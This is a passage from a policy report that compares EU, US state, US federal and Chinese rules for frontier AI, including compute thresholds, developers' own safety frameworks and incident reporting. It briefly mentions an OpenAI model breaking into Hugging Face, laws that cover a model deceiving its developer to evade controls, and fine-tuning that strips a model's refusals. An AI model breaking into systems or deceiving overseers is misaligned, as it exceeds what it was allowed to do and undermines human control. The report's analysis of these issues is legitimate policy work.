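The amendments also centralized some supervision by giving the AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can therefore examine Claude both as a model and as a chatbot. National authorities supervise most other companies that build on Claude. If one of those companies makes tenant-screening software that discriminates because of a fault in the model, the national authority and the AI Office may each see only part of the problem.

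### Frontier laws in three American states

After the veto of SB 1047, American states moved away from liability for frontier developers and towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws closely based on it. All three laws apply to developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

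California law requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models for those capabilities, and responds when a model reaches a threshold. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

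SB 53 excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that is already public in much the same form, provided the source isn't an AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's model, so developers can no longer use one open-weight release to justify the next.

When developers release a new frontier model, California's law also requires them to publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. As in Europe, they must disclose these restrictions, but the law does not dictate what they should be.

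| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

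New York's law originally covered models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's. The final version differs from California's law mainly in its regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to write further rules, so it could make the duties more specific without new legislation.

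Illinois went further on checking compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets competence and conflict-of-interest requirements for the auditor, and that large developers must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Neither the framework nor the audit is due yet. According to Wilson Sonsini, these requirements take effect after most of the law's other provisions.

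These laws affect the virologist only through her model's developer, and they do not affect the landlord. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois law governs how companies build the most powerful systems, not what businesses later do with them. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, each state's law covers any developer whose models people in that state can use, so a developer gains little by locating elsewhere.

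### Colorado and Texas

Colorado's law is the one that would help the rental applicants. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) explains that the new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that process personal data and materially influence important decisions about people. These decisions include housing, employment, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

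A landlord covered by the law must give clear notice before letting the ranking influence his choice. If he rejects someone, he has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and explain the tool's part in it, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that the rejected applicant can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. Those rights are close to an ideal remedy for an applicant whose payslip was misread.

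The remedy is limited because many of the businesses likely to use these tools are exempt and only the attorney general can enforce the law, as EPIC, a privacy group, notes. The legislature also removed some of the most demanding parts of the 2024 Act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that companies no longer have to assess a system's impact in advance, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that they no longer have a specific duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An applicant can correct an error in her own file, but she would struggle to notice that the tool ranks a whole ethnic group lower, a pattern the 2024 Act would have made companies look for.

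Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is much narrower than HB 1709, the earlier bill that might have required an impact assessment for a job advertisement. The act forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intention of unlawfully discriminating, inciting self-harm or crime, or violating constitutional rights. An unequal result alone does not prove intent, so a landlord who carelessly relies on a biased ranking would probably not violate this law, though he might still violate housing law. Texas also does not require him to tell applicants about the ranking. Honest businesses can comply with a rule like this more easily than with Colorado's, but it does not address honest mistakes like the landlord's.

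### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in what triggers their main duties.

| Proposal | What triggers its main duties | Distinctive feature |
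|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Developing frontier models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Plans to release an advanced model | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Running a frontier AI company, rapid growth in capabilities, or harm to third parties | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions |

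The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that some researchers proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act combines several approaches: it would place evaluators inside the developer's company whatever their tests found, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make the developer liable when a model harms an outsider without anyone intending it. That liability would address break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where there was no user to punish. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

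None of the three would set rules for tenant screening. All would leave stronger state laws in place, which is a recent change. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that would have overridden state laws on developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that the draft would not have overridden laws of general applicability. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that overriding so many state laws made it harmful on balance.

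The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, kept part of this idea. It would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. States would generally have kept their authority over deployment and use, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised version drops this narrower override where a state's law is stronger, so Illinois could keep its audits.

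### China's rules on services

China regulates AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, hold providers responsible for illegal content, and a company whose service could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures exempt AI that companies and laboratories develop but do not offer to the Chinese public, so they do not regulate a dangerous model during training. A separate AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, discusses dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. It suggests grading risk by how capable a system is, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it, which combines both approaches in one scale. But the framework is not legally binding.

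### Compute as a substitute for capability

The European and American laws on frontier models start with a count of training operations. Engineers commonly estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and the number of tokens in the training data. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

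The model would be above the European threshold but well below the American one. European law would require its developer to look for systemic risks, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would not apply to it. The calculation does not show whether the model can guide a novice through making a toxin, which could depend on whether the 20 trillion tokens included virology papers.

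A compute threshold can cover unremarkable models and miss dangerous ones. Crowell & Moring write that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027. Some of those will be unremarkable by then, but their developers will still fall under the law. Better training methods also produce capable models with fewer operations. European law can correct for both problems because the Commission may designate a model below the threshold or accept a provider's argument that one above it is harmless. The three state laws have no equivalent way to cover a smaller but dangerous model.

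A similar problem arises when someone modifies a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can take on the duties of a new model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, that means more than 10^25 operations. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule sensibly exempts a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but also someone who removes the safeguards and publishes the result. If that person intends no crime and offers no high-risk system, the AI Act may impose no duties on them.

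### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

SB 53 turns large developers' voluntary promises to follow their own frameworks into a legal duty, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York similarly requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this reliance on company frameworks as a sign of an emerging consensus about how to regulate frontier AI.

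The approach has advantages because developers know their models best and can update a framework faster than legislators can amend a statute. But it also penalises companies for being precise. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that succeeds on half of a set of hacking tasks, and another promises to respond appropriately to significant cyber risks. If both release the same dangerous model, and it succeeds on half the tasks, the first has clearly broken the law, while the second can argue that it has not. California lets a company revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the first company could also raise its threshold.

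This may be partly why Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can reasonably want to publish goals without risking a fine if it misses them. For outsiders, however, the separation means the more demanding document is probably the less enforceable one.

Auditors under Illinois's law will be able to find that a company skipped a test or lowered a safeguard without recording it, but they will have little basis for objecting to a badly placed threshold if the law does not say where it should be. European law is stronger here, at least on paper, because the AI Act itself requires providers to reduce systemic risk, regardless of what their own frameworks say. The AI Office could therefore fine a provider that faithfully followed a weak framework. The Office has had this power for only four months, and it will need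 considerable expertise to challenge a company about its own model.

### Governments and near misses

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Neither law would therefore have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because a statute that exempts the customer adds no limits to a contract allowing "all lawful uses". There are arguments for these exemptions, since the EU leaves national security to its member states and a single American state cannot run federal defence policy. But they leave autonomous weapons and much intelligence work outside both capability thresholds and use restrictions.

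Incident reporting has a less deliberate gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws generally define a critical safety incident by actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also count a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. Nobody died when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, so unless the model also deceived OpenAI in this way, the company might have had no duty to report one of the clearest warnings of 2026. The Great American AI Act would have dropped the requirement of actual harm, but its definition left out deception, which the state laws cover. The European Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which probably covers a break-in of this kind.

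### Double duties

Large developers can mostly manage the overlaps between these laws. A company can write one framework that satisfies Europe and all three states, and can meet every incident deadline by preparing for the shortest. Businesses that use models carry a heavier burden. A company that sells tenant-screening software built on Claude in both Denver and Munich would have to notify applicants and explain rejections under Colorado's law, meet the AI Act's requirements from December 2027, and follow Anthropic's usage policy throughout.

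These duties differ. Colorado gives some applicants a human review after they are rejected, while Anthropic requires one before the landlord acts on the ranking. Europe requires a system that people can oversee, and the system's provider must prove this in advance. The software company could satisfy all three by having a qualified person check every ranking and keeping good records, which would cost more but catch more misread payslips. The landlord who types his thirty applications straight into a chatbot has to consider the same three sets of rules without a compliance department, and there is very little chance that anyone will check whether he follows them.
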